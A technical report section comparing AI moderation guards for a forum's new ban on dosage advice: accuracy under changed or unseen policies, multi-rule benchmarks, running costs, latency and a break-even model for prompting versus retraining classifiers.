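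Zhan and colleagues also tested each trained model on communities other than its own, which gives a rough idea of how well a classifier performs when the rules change and it isn't retrained.

| Community tested | Trained on its own labels, average | Trained on another community's labels, average | Best model from another community | GPT-4o, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/IAmA | 78.4% | 63.7% | 75% | 72.5% |
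| r/askscience | 72.4% | 58.0% | 65% | 54.1% |
| r/movies | 83.0% | 68.6% | 80% | 79.8% |

Moving to another community lowered accuracy by between 14 and 15 points each time. On average, transferred models were less accurate than GPT-4o in two of the three communities.

Zhan and colleagues are more optimistic, because the best transferred model beat the best large model in all three. But they identified it by checking every candidate against the new community's labels, which a community without labels can't do. They also found no reliable way to guess which model would transfer best. They tested whether models transferred better between communities with similar rules, once for each of three models in each of 15 communities. Two of the 45 correlations were statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. Testing for similar descriptions gave the same result, and testing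 for similar size gave no significant correlations.

Combining several trained models avoids having to pick one. A follow-up paper, *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), weighted the votes of models trained on seven communities and reached an F1 of 0.72 on 30 others. Flagging every comment in a test set where half the comments break the rules gives an F1 of 0.67, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

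Zhan and colleagues gave each transferred model the rules it had trained with, not the new community's, on the assumption that a new community might not have any. The new community's rules might not have helped much anyway, because the same rules accompanied all 8,000 of a model's training examples, so training didn't require the model to use them. *Asking for It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models trained on many communities, each with its own rules, generalize well to communities and rules that weren't in their training data. The poor transfer in *SLM-Mod* is therefore probably due more to training with a single set of rules than to the models' size.

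Amending a policy is also a much smaller change than moving a classifier to another community. When the forum bans dosage advice, its users, its slang and most of its rules stay the same, so its classifier should lose far less than 14 points in overall accuracy. But the Reddit figures overstate how well it would enforce the new rule. A classifier from r/politics does fairly well in r/IAmA because both communities remove insults, whereas the forum's old labels mark every dosage post as harmless and so don't help its classifier recognize the posts that are now banned.

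## Accuracy on definitions of harm the guard has not seen

When the forum first bans dosage advice, it has no past decisions to train on or look up, so its guard has to apply a definition that none of its training labels reflected. The difficulty depends on what changed. The forum may only have rewritten its ban on drug sales in plainer words. It may have moved the boundary of a harm the guard was trained on, for example by allowing cannabis sales. Or it may have banned something that none of the guard's training policies covered, as when a guard trained on drug sales has to judge advice on doses. Most published tests of "unseen" policies move a boundary within a familiar harm, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well a guard will judge a new one.

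### The same rule in other words

If a rewrite keeps the policy's meaning, the safest response is to keep the guard and any working prompt unchanged. If the forum wants the prompt to match its new public wording, the evidence favors a frontier general model. Weng and colleagues found no excess flips in GPT-5.6-sol after rewording, but an excess flip rate of up to 10.4 percent in smaller general models.

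Specialized guards may depend on a policy's layout as well as its wording. *PolicyShiftGuard* compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter image guard. The version that always saw its training policies in the same order with the same labels had an average F1 of 65.7 percent. Shuffling the order and labels during training raised the average to 72.9 percent. A forum whose guard was trained on a fixed layout should probably keep that layout when it edits its policy.

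### Held-out policies in familiar harm areas

To test CoPE on changed definitions of harm, Chakrabarti and colleagues held a random selection of posts and policy variants out of training. These policies were new to the model but covered the same seven harm areas as the training policies. Zentropi used the same design in May 2026 to compare CoPE-B-A4B with newer models. The last column below excludes toxic speech, and the middle column shows why.

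| Model | Average F1, seven areas | F1, toxic speech | Average F1, other six areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 26B, the base model of CoPE-B-A4B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

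CoPE-B-A4B's whole lead over GPT-5.4 comes from toxic speech. GPT-5.4 caught every violation of the toxicity policy, but only 41 percent of its flags were correct, as one would expect if it used the everyday meaning of "toxic" instead of the CoPE team's narrower definition. CoPE-B-A4B had trained on other policies about toxicity, and 76 percent of its flags were correct. Its training with contradictory policies seems to help most when a policy defines a familiar word in an unusual way.

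However, Zentropi made both the model and the test, and its models' scores vary a lot between test sets. The first CoPE had an F1 of 0.91 on hate speech in the December 2025 paper and 0.81 in the May 2026 comparison, a difference much larger than a gap of 0.03 between two models.

The one outside test is also less favorable to CoPE. On its developers' own hate speech data, the first CoPE scored 91 percent, GPT-4o 87, ShieldGemma 80 and Llama Guard 3 74. On Ethos, a public hate speech benchmark, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84 percent, Llama Guard 3 83 and ShieldGemma 82. Ethos probably follows a conventional notion of hate speech, so a guard can do well on it without following the policy closely. Even so, CoPE has a clear advantage over fixed-taxonomy guards only in tests that its developers built.

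Guard training raised Gemma's score by 0.05 on average. On drug policies, the kind relevant to the forum, Gemma without guard training scored higher than CoPE-B-A4B (0.81 against 0.76), and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.87. That part of the test has only about 30 violations, so none of these gaps is reliable.

The averages for fixed-taxonomy guards hide some good results. ShieldGemma scored 0.83 on sexual content, slightly above CoPE-B-A4B, but on violence it caught 5 percent of the violations and had an F1 of 0.09. A fixed-taxonomy guard can do well on an unseen policy that happens to resemble its own categories, but the forum can only find out whether its policy is one of these by testing the guard.

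### The same image under different policies

Tests of different policies usually use different content, which makes it hard to tell whether a guard's error comes from the policy or the content. Two image studies from 2026 avoid this problem by changing the policy while keeping the image the same.

Piao and colleagues took unsafe images from an existing test set and had an image editor change only the offending part, for example turning a weapon into a camera. People then labeled both versions under five policies. The score is the average F1 over the five policies, with accuracy replacing F1 for the most permissive one, under which every image is safe.

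They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter general model, Qwen2.5-VL, on one policy at a time. After training on the most permissive policy, the model called everything safe, so it scored 100 under that policy and 0 under the other four. Reinforcement learning on the same policy didn't cause this collapse. Training on the strictest policy raised F1 under that policy from 70 to 84 percent and changed the other four scores by at most 7 points, which is much less damage than the paper suggests when it refers to severe drops.

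Guards that other developers had trained on a fixed taxonomy did badly. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 percent on the benchmark built around its own taxonomy but 32.8 percent on the five policies, where Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.7 percent with no guard training. QwenGuard had also lost some of its ability to follow instructions. When the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the number of cars in a picture, it replied with a safety assessment. Piao and colleagues' own guard, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 45.6 percent, and 49.4 percent when they trained it on edited images. On 62 pairs of images, 49.4 percent is no real improvement over Qwen2.5-VL's 48.7 percent.

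*PolicyShiftGuard* reports a larger test, PolicyShiftBench, and a much better result for a trained guard. The test covers seven kinds of harm, with several policies for each. For example, a policy for medical education allows nudity that a policy for families forbids. One training policy, for a museum archive, allows nudes in classical paintings but forbids swimwear.

To label so many combinations, the researchers had three vision models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or came from a news report, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A short program for each policy then turned these facts into a verdict. The final test has 2,000 items built from 265 images, so each image appears under seven or eight combinations of policies.

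The main score counts correct label flips. For each image and kind of harm, the researchers take every pair of policies that require opposite verdicts and count the pair only if the guard gets both right. If two policies forbid an image and two allow it, there are four such pairs. A guard that is right under three of the four policies has 75 percent accuracy but gets only two of the four pairs right. A guard that always answers "unsafe" has 50 percent accuracy and an F1 of 67 but gets no pairs right.

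| Model | F1, policies from training | Flip score, policies from training | F1, held-out policies | Flip score, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 3 billion | 85.6 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 61.7 | 32.1 | 37.1 | 22.6 |
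| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 29.0 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3 billion | 63.6 | 4.2 | 54.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL shows why the flip score matters. Its F1 on held-out policies is close to GPT-5.4's, but the guard almost never reverses a verdict when the policy changes.

Training Qwen2.5-VL as a guard improved its flip score on held-out policies far more than increasing its size did. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the score from 0 to 22.6, while training the 7-billion-parameter version as a guard raised it to 70.4. But that guard's F1 was 20 points lower on the held-out policies than on the familiar ones, and the 3-billion-parameter guard's was almost 38 points lower. On the held-out policies, the 7-billion-parameter guard also scored lower than Gemini 3 Flash, which had trained on neither set.

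The guard's training had two stages. It first learned from 3,000 examples with shuffled policies. It then saw 1,908 pairs, each consisting of one image with a policy that forbids it and another that allows it. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, each pair added the penalty

L = max(0, m − (s_forbid − s_allow)),

where s_forbid and s_allow are the scores for "unsafe" under the two policies, and m is the gap the researchers want between them. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the penalty is 0.8. It disappears only once the forbidding policy raises the score by at least 1. Without this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter guard's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2 even though it trained on the same pairs. The stage had a price, too. It raised the flip score on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8.

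The guard had some advantages over the general models. The held-out policies cover the same seven kinds of harm as its training policies, and the same procedure labeled the training and test images. The guard could therefore have learned what the annotating models count as, say, a suggestive pose. People who judged a sample of the held-out items got 90 percent right. On the full set, Gemini 3 Flash got 78 percent right and the guard got 70 percent.

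When a policy moves the boundary of a harm the guard was trained on, the evidence favors a policy-following guard, at least among models small enough to run cheaply. Such a guard can match or beat much larger general models at changing its verdict when the policy changes, though the best of those models may still make fewer errors overall. A fixed-taxonomy guard is a poor choice in this case unless the new boundary matches its own.

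### Naming every broken rule

Real policies contain many rules that interact, but most of the tests described so far require only a yes or no. In SafePyramid, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, the guard must list every rule that a conversation breaks. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, covering ten areas such as privacy, fraud and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, 3,000 in all.

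- The easiest policy has about 16 independent rules. Some are decoys on the same topic that the conversation doesn't break.
- The next keeps those rules and adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29. An exception can cancel a violation, and a condition can create one.
- The hardest has about 33 rules built on invented concepts, which the policy defines.

Four language models wrote and checked the benchmark. One wrote the conversations, and each of the other three wrote one level of policies. For every policy, the three models that hadn't written it voted on which rules the conversation broke. Human experts reviewed random samples and agreed with more than 90 percent of the results.

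In the main test, a model reads the whole policy and lists the rules that were broken. In an easier version, it judges one rule at a time and is given the related parts of the policy. The table shows how often the resulting list was exactly right.

| Model | Whole policy: independent rules | Whole policy: exceptions | Whole policy: invented concepts | One at a time: independent rules | One at a time: exceptions | One at a time: invented concepts |
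|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | – | – | – | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A yes-or-no verdict would be far easier to get right, because the conversations contain violations of between five and seven rules on average. A guard that always answered "violation" would be right about most of them.

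The number of individual mistakes gives a fairer picture than the share of exact lists. Zhang and colleagues report a disagreement rate,

D = (missed rules + wrongly listed rules) / (rules on either the correct list or the model's list).

If the correct list has G rules, the number of mistakes must lie between D × G and D × G / (1 − D). By this calculation, GPT-5.5 makes about 0.6 mistakes per conversation with independent rules, about 1 with exceptions, and between 2 and 3 with invented concepts. Because the policies also get longer, it misjudges just under 4 percent of the rules in each of the first two cases and between 6 and 9 percent in the last. Much of its fall from 54.0 to 35.3 percent therefore comes from having more rules to get right. However, the added conditions make the error share with exceptions look lower, because a condition can make another rule count as broken but never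 belongs on the list itself.

Mistakes in the benchmark's labels would lower every score. If the labels were right for 98 percent of rules, a perfect guard would match the full list for a 33-rule policy only about half the time. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well people do on the task. They also left refusals out of the scores, which can raise the scores of models that refuse. GPT-5.5 refused in 7.9 percent of cases, and counting those as failures would lower its average exact score from 34.9 to about 32 percent.

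### How an exception reverses a verdict

In one of the conversations, a user asks how a start-up can anonymize voice recordings from people's homes so that it can store them without asking for consent each time. The chatbot suggests distorting the voices and removing identifying data, but adds that this does not replace consent under strict laws.

Under the easiest policy, the reply breaks Rule 12, which forbids offering anonymization methods as a way around consent. The next policy adds Rule 19, which waives Rule 12 if the user asks about anonymization after the conversation has named a specific strict privacy law. The chatbot must then explain the methods and warn that they may not replace consent. An earlier reply had named such a law, and the chatbot gave the warning, so its reply breaks neither rule under this policy.

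Other changes in the same policy have the opposite effect. Rule 7 requires any code example to come with advice to consult a professional, which the chatbot gave. A new condition also requires a warning about legal penalties when the user mentions a tight deadline. The chatbot left that out, so its reply now breaks Rule 7. The conversation broke six rules under the easiest policy. Under the new one it breaks seven, only three of which were among those six. A guard that returned only yes or no would give the same answer under both policies.

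In 43 percent of the exception errors that Zhang and colleagues sampled, GPT-5.5 applied an exception whose conditions the conversation didn't meet. With independent rules, it tended to react to familiar words. In one conversation, the chatbot said that some people might credit an AI that wrote most of a paper, but that journals don't accept AI as an author. GPT-5.5 flagged this under a rule against suggesting that AI could qualify as a co-author.

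The forum's exemption for recovery stories could lead to similar mistakes. A guard might exempt a post because it contains the word "recovery", even if the post goes on to recommend a dose.

### Judging one rule at a time

The gpt-oss-safeguard models almost never listed the broken rules exactly when they had to read a whole policy with exceptions. When the larger model checked one rule at a time, it got 42.3 percent of the lists exactly right. Zhang and colleagues summarize such gains with a score that gives partial credit. If G rules are broken, a list passes at threshold t when the number of missed rules and the number of wrongly listed rules are each at most (1 − t) × G, rounded down. The score averages the pass rates for t = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. With six broken rules, a list that misses one rule, wrongly includes one, or does both earns half credit.

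By this measure, judging rules separately raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's average from 23.6 to 52.4 percent, but GPT-5.5's only from 54.2 to 55.5 percent. The guard can evidently apply most single rules, even with their exceptions, but is much less accurate when it has to apply thirty at once. GPT-5.5's average barely changed, but its exact score rose by 16 points on policies with exceptions and fell by 6 on independent rules.

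This makes the smaller model a serious option for the forum. The drug policy has only a few prohibitions, so the forum could ask the model about each one separately, along with its exceptions. Someone would have to keep those groupings up to date, because an exception in the wrong prompt has no effect.

Not every policy-following guard benefits. DynaGuard, which outscored GPT-4o-mini on its own benchmark, almost never produced a correct list here, even with one rule at a time. FlexGuard, which also accepts custom policies, produced a correct list in 26.7 percent of cases with independent rules but only 6.2 percent of cases with exceptions. Its official prompt adds the operator's rules to seven built-in harm categories, so FlexGuard can flag a conversation that breaks none of the operator's rules.

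### Concepts that exist only in the policy

The hardest SafePyramid policies come closest to defining a harm that no model has seen before. For the start-up's conversation, the policy defines a state called "Lapsed Standing", which begins once the chatbot has given ready-to-use instructions and the user has admitted that the company isn't properly registered. After that, the chatbot may not give any more such instructions. In the conversation, the chatbot outlines the steps for storing the recordings, the user says that the start-up isn't fully registered, and the chatbot later breaks the rule by supplying sample code. A guard that relied on a general definition of privacy harms would have no basis for treating the company's registration as relevant.

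Every model did badly on these policies. Gathering the relevant text raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score only to 8.0 percent and made no difference to GPT-5.5. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting added 14.5 points to its partial-credit score on policies with invented concepts and 5.5 points on those with exceptions, but made little difference on those with independent rules. On a subset of 900 cases, Zhang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, software that lets a model work through a task in steps and check its results. This raised the exact score from 33.3 to 41.1 percent on policies with exceptions, but only from 19.4 to 20.4 percent on those with invented concepts.

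For the image guard, by contrast, *PolicyShiftGuard* reports that teaching the 7-billion-parameter version to write out its reasoning lowered its average F1 from 76.9 to 64.6. The policies were short and the labels followed mechanically from visible facts, so the model had less to work out. Extra reasoning seems worthwhile mainly when the policy contains definitions the model has to combine.

### A harm outside the guard's training

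None of these tests measures how well a guard judges a whole area of harm that was deliberately left out of its training, so the evidence on new harms is indirect. Some of it is also easy to misread because benchmarks with new policies often have new input formats too.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show in *UNIGUARD* how much the format can matter. They took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and rewrote each in several forms, including a single message, a long conversation and a log of a software agent's actions. They trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to recognize the same case in every form.

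| Model | F1, PolicyGuardBench | F1, DynaBench | F1, ATBench (logs of agents' actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 4.3 | 56.7 | 9.8 |
| UniGuard, 0.6 billion | 64.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuard, 4 billion | 87.6 | 72.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 66.5 |

PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench both supply their own policies. UniGuard gained 60 points on PolicyGuardBench, although its training varied the format of the cases, not the rules. When Pham and colleagues added training data with explicit safety policies, scores improved mainly on PolicyGuardBench, so learning to use a policy in one setting didn't carry over well to the others. PolicyGuard is a more extreme case. It was trained for this kind of test, and it scored highest on PolicyGuardBench and lowest on the agents' logs.

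UniGuard's score of 64.8 may not show that it makes much use of the policies, either, since flagging every case would score slightly higher if half the cases were violations. Pham and colleagues don't claim that UniGuard handles areas of harm or policies beyond those they studied.

Some evidence favors small guards. DynaGuard made few mistakes on industry-specific rules, so an unfamiliar subject isn't always an obstacle. But Zhang and colleagues point out that many DynaBench rules, such as a ban on emojis, are closer to ordinary instructions than to definitions of harm.

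On balance, a general model with the policy in its prompt is the better first choice for a new harm. GPT-5.5 did better than every policy-following guard on invented concepts, and GPT-5.2 was the only model in the table above that did well on all three tests. This is probably because a large general model's training data usually covers harms that are missing from a guard's training. For example, CoPE's training on drug sales may not have covered dosage advice, but GPT-5.5's training data presumably included a lot of text about doses, overdoses and the slang for both.

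## Running costs, delay and the break-even point

A large general model may be the best first guard for the forum's new ban on dosage advice, but it would have to make a million decisions a day. Whether the forum can afford this depends on how much text the model processes per post and how often the forum would otherwise have to retrain a classifier.

### What one verdict costs

Companies that host models charge by the token, with one price for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes. If a guard needs k calls to judge a post, the post costs

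p = k × [a × (policy tokens + content tokens) + b × written tokens],

where a is the price of a token read and b the price of a token written. For ordinary language models, a is between $0.20 and $10 per million tokens and b is about five times a, according to Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. Almeida founded TypeSafe, which sells the decision model Jev as a cheaper alternative.

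Suppose the forum gives its guard five policies, each as long as the drug policy, for a total of 1,500 tokens, and the average post has 200 tokens. A prompted model processes 1,700 tokens per post, 88 percent of which are policy, while a fixed-taxonomy guard processes only the post. Zentropi lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens, so each verdict costs $0.0085 and checking a day's posts costs $8,500.

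This estimate assumes the model writes almost nothing. If it writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the reasoning costs as much as reading all five policies, and the daily bill rises to $16,000.

Token use also depends on the number of calls per post and the policies included in each call. If the forum makes five calls per post, each with one policy, the model processes every policy once and the post five times, or 2,500 tokens in total. If every call includes all five policies, the total is 8,500. The model card *Shieldstral 1.0* recommends one call per policy, so each prompt should contain only the policy being checked. The test on Bluesky's policy used the more token-heavy arrangement, running Shieldstral ten times per post with the full policy text each time.

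OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16 percent of total compute in some recent launches. It accepted this share at launch, when its rules are strictest. Each chatbot reply is also already expensive to produce, whereas a forum spends very little on showing a post, so a guard that reasons about every post could easily become the forum's largest computing expense.

### Processing the policy once

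Most of the 1,700 tokens are the same for every post. In most language models, the computation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 1,500 tokens, the server can store the results for those tokens, reuse them, and start computing at the first token that differs. This is called prefix caching.

The server can reuse its processing of the policy only if the policy comes before the post, as it does in the forum's prompt. A username or the current time at the top would make prompts differ from the first line onward, leaving nothing to reuse. Similar past cases also belong after the policy, because they change from post to post. An amendment adds very little to running costs, because the server processes the new text only once before reusing it for the next million posts.

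Zentropi built the software that runs its guard CoPE-B-S1 around this kind of reuse. The company notes that most decision models are designed for long content and short questions, but in moderation the policy is usually longer than the content.

If a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, each post costs as much as 350 ordinary tokens. This cuts the bill for Claude Opus 4.6 by 79 percent, from $8,500 to $1,750 a day. Caching doesn't lower the price of text the model writes, so 300 tokens of reasoning per post would still add $7,500 a day. It also makes separate calls relatively more expensive, because the model has to read the post again in every call. Five calls with one policy each would cost as much as 1,150 ordinary tokens, more than three times the price of a single call.

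### How long a verdict takes

A model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. The length of the answer therefore has a large effect on the delay. The 7-billion-parameter image guard in *PolicyShiftGuard* usually answers within five tokens and takes 163.9 milliseconds, compared with 273.3 for the general model it was built from. The original CoPE, which writes a single character, takes under 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues. In *SHIELD* (2025), a safety layer for models that read images, classifying an input took 2.65 seconds with GPT-5-mini and 1.23 seconds with a lighter model.

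A small guard isn't always fast. *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard* (Arora, 2025) reports that deploying this fixed-taxonomy guard added 1 to 1.5 seconds of delay. Hardware and prompt length can affect delay more than the type of guard does. *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a version of the Shieldstral guard for Apple devices, takes 123.6 milliseconds for 256 tokens on an M4 Max laptop chip and 232.5 milliseconds for 512, so doubling the prompt nearly doubles the time. On a phone, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* records about 1.8 seconds for a 95-token prompt. At that speed, the forum's 1,700 tokens would take about half a minute.

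The forum also needs enough capacity for all its traffic. A million posts a day is about 12 a second, or nearly 20,000 tokens a second with the policies included. The M4 Max processes about 2,200 tokens a second, so the forum would need nine of them for average traffic and more for busy evenings. One M4 Max would almost be enough if the policies were cached, but this version of Shieldstral keeps no cache.

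When a verdict takes seconds, the operator can show the content first and check it afterwards. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal guard this way to spare users the wait while keeping the ability to intervene. On the forum, a few people might see a dosage post before the operator removes it. That may be acceptable in a discussion thread but not in a live chat, where most of the audience reads a message within seconds.

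### Guards that write nothing

Decision models avoid the slow step because they write no text. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) reports that TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026 and that about ten companies released something similar within weeks.

A request to Jev contains the material to judge and a set of questions, each answered with a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score. Jev answers all the questions at once. It can return only the listed answers, so it can't refuse in prose or produce a reply that software can't read, though it can still be wrong. It costs $0.042 per million tokens read, and the answers are free.

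Almeida describes Jev as about 100 times faster and more efficient than existing language models of similar ability. Outside measurements show a smaller lead over cheap general models. On one support ticket with four questions, Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) recorded 0.45 seconds for Jev and 1.38 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) tested 21 systems on 534 decisions averaging about 950 tokens. A thousand decisions cost $0.040 with Jev and about six times as much, $0.242, with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored higher on the site's 100-point intelligence scale (97 against 90). A hundredfold lead in speed is plausible only against large models that reason at length.

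TypeSafe gives Jev's response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds, but Benchmark Heaven measured a median of 650 milliseconds from a server in Germany. TypeSafe mostly tests from the West Coast of the United States, where its servers are, so distance probably accounts for some of the difference. The list price is better supported than the response time. Karo (2026), in *What Is Jev?*, paid $0.000126 for a request with four questions, which corresponds to 3,000 tokens at the list price. Almeida concedes that TypeSafe can't prove its price isn't subsidized, so a forum that relies on that price should work out how a higher one would affect its budget.

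CoPE-B-S1, a decision model that Zentropi trained for moderation, costs $0.01 per million tokens after a free introductory allowance. Operators can also run it on their own machines. One call can cover up to 26 policies. Putting several questions in one prompt usually lets one answer influence the others, so Zentropi trained the model to keep its answers independent. Zentropi still suggests rerunning uncertain decisions individually before taking a sensitive action.

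Musubi's PolicyLM places a marker before each category in the operator's policy, processes the policy and the post together, and computes a probability from the model's internal state at each marker. Musubi says the 1.7-billion-parameter version takes less than 50 milliseconds per message, according to the Ukrainian news report *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026).

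According to Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, the smaller version relies mostly on the content itself and doesn't reliably change its verdict when an operator edits a single clause. The forum's ban on dosage advice is such an edit. The policy and the post also share a window of 2,048 tokens, so a 1,500-token policy would leave about 550 for the post. Musubi recommends a short name and one or two lines of rules per category, which is too little for the drug policy's definitions and four exceptions.

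Shieldstral also gives its score without writing any reasoning. On Mistral's own test of new policies, *Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3 percent, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is almost seven times as large and wrote out its reasoning. The loss is small given how much cheaper each verdict is. However, the test measures whether a guard can distinguish closely related kinds of harm, such as violence and kidnapping. It doesn't involve policies with many exceptions, where reasoning should help more.

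Most independent accuracy tests cover tasks other than moderation. Saha had six decision models look for errors in 100 records of an apartment-leasing agent's work. Models from Perplexity, Liquid and OpenAI could reach 80 percent on both precision and recall, while the other three, including Jev, could not. Bennett found that the leading models were similarly accurate at detecting hallucinations, evaluating chatbots and routing agents' requests, but differed in speed, price and sensitivity to the wording of a question. Benchmark Heaven reports that an open imitation of Jev, built on a 4-billion-parameter general model, got 72 percent of one set of yes/no questions right when "yes" came first and 21 percent when "no" did. A forum that tries a cheap decision model should test each question with the answers in both orders.

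### The break-even interval

Suppose the policy changes every T days, the forum gets N posts a day, and each retraining costs R. Let p be the cost per post of the prompted model and s that of the retrained classifier. Between one change and the next, the prompted model costs N × p × T and the classifier costs R + N × s × T. These are equal when

T* = R / (N × (p − s)).

The prompted model is cheaper if the policy changes more often than once every T* days; otherwise, retraining is cheaper. R should include only the costs that retraining adds, such as training labels and compute.

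Assume that R is $20,000, the classifier costs $2 a day to run, and the prompted model processes 1,700 million tokens a day. At $0.03 per million tokens, the prompted model costs $51 a day, so T* is 20,000 / 49, or about 408 days. At $5 per million, it costs $8,500 a day, and T* falls to about 2.4 days.

The table uses Zentropi's November 2026 price list. The reasoning column adds 300 output tokens per post, each priced at five times an input token. The last column assumes no reasoning and a 90 percent discount on cached policy tokens, a discount that some providers may not offer.

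| Guard | Price per million tokens | Cost per day | T* | T* with reasoning | T* with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-S1 | $0.01 | $17 | 1,333 days | – | 13,333 days |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.03 | $51 | 408 days | 213 days | 2,353 days |
| Jev | $0.042 | $71 | 288 days | – | 1,575 days |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $4,250 | 4.7 days | 2.5 days | 23 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $8,500 | 2.4 days | 1.3 days | 11 days |

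A forum that revises its policy twice a year would spend about $40,700 a year on the classifier, nearly all of it on retraining, compared with $18,600 on gpt-oss-120b without reasoning and $3.1 million on Claude Opus 4.6. Even Google's advertising policies, which changed about every ten days in 2025, don't change often enough to justify either of the two expensive models without caching. Frequent change is therefore a good reason to put the policy in a prompt, but at this volume it rarely justifies using a frontier model.

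Small general models fall in between. Benchmark Heaven's costs cover whole decisions, including any text the model writes, so they are more reliable than a calculation from list prices. At those rates, a million decisions a day, at about 950 tokens each, would cost $242 with GPT-5.6 Luna (a T* of 83 days) and $594 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (34 days). A platform that amends its rules every month could reasonably choose either.

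CoPE-B-S1 weakens the old trade-off between flexibility and low cost in a guard. At its price, processing 200 million tokens of posts would cost $2 a day, the same as the classifier's assumed cost. The remaining $15 of CoPE-B-S1's daily cost pays for processing the policies. Retraining the classifier would save money only if the policies stayed unchanged for more than three and a half years. If CoPE-B-S1 is accurate enough on the forum's rules, cost is no longer much of a reason to train a fixed-taxonomy guard.

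Two of the assumptions can change this result a lot. One is the retraining cost R, to which T* is proportional, and $20,000 is high if a language model can write the labels. With R at $1,000, T* falls to 67 days for CoPE-B-S1 and 20 for gpt-oss-120b, and retraining becomes cheaper for a forum with two revisions a year. The classifier would then cost $2,730 a year and CoPE-B-S1 $6,205, but a few days of an engineer's time would use up the saving.

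Low traffic favors prompting, because retraining costs about the same for a small forum as for a large one. With 10,000 posts a day, Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85 a day. If the classifier still costs $2 a day and R is $20,000, T* is 241 days. A small forum that revises its rules twice a year would therefore save money by prompting, even with one of the most expensive models in the table.

### Violations missed during retraining

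The formula leaves out the time that retraining takes. Until the new guard is ready, the old classifier continues to miss dosage advice. A new guard with 90 percent recall would catch 4,500 of the 5,000 dosage posts each day. If retraining takes five days longer than editing a prompt, the forum therefore misses 22,500 posts that it could have caught. A five-month difference, which is possible when experts write the labels, raises that number to 675,000.

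To include this in the break-even interval, let D be the extra days that retraining takes, m the additional violations missed per day, and h the cost of the harm done by each one:

T* = (R + D × m × h) / (N × (p − s)).

Few forums could estimate h, the harm done by each missed post, but they can calculate how high it must be for Claude Opus 4.6 to break even with the classifier. With two revisions a year and no caching, that figure is about $68 if the delay is five days and $2.26 if it is five months. Bad dosage advice can kill someone, so neither figure is absurd. But gpt-oss-120b or CoPE-B-S1 would also avoid the delay, at less than a hundredth of the price. The delay therefore justifies paying for Opus only if these cheaper models can't apply the new rule.

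After a rule is relaxed, the delay instead causes the forum to remove posts that are now allowed. If the forum started allowing cannabis posts, an outdated classifier would keep flagging 4,500 of them a day.

A retrained classifier may eventually make up for its late start if it is more accurate. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the 25,000 drug violations a day and a prompted guard catches 85 percent. The outdated classifier catches 18,000, so the prompted guard catches 3,250 more on each day of the delay. Once retrained, the classifier catches 1,250 more a day than the prompted guard. It needs 13 days to catch up after a five-day delay and 390 days after a five-month delay. If a forum changes its policy twice a year, a classifier delayed by five months would be outdated again before it caught up, but one delayed by five days would be ahead for more than five months out of every six.

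## Combining guards and putting a new policy into force

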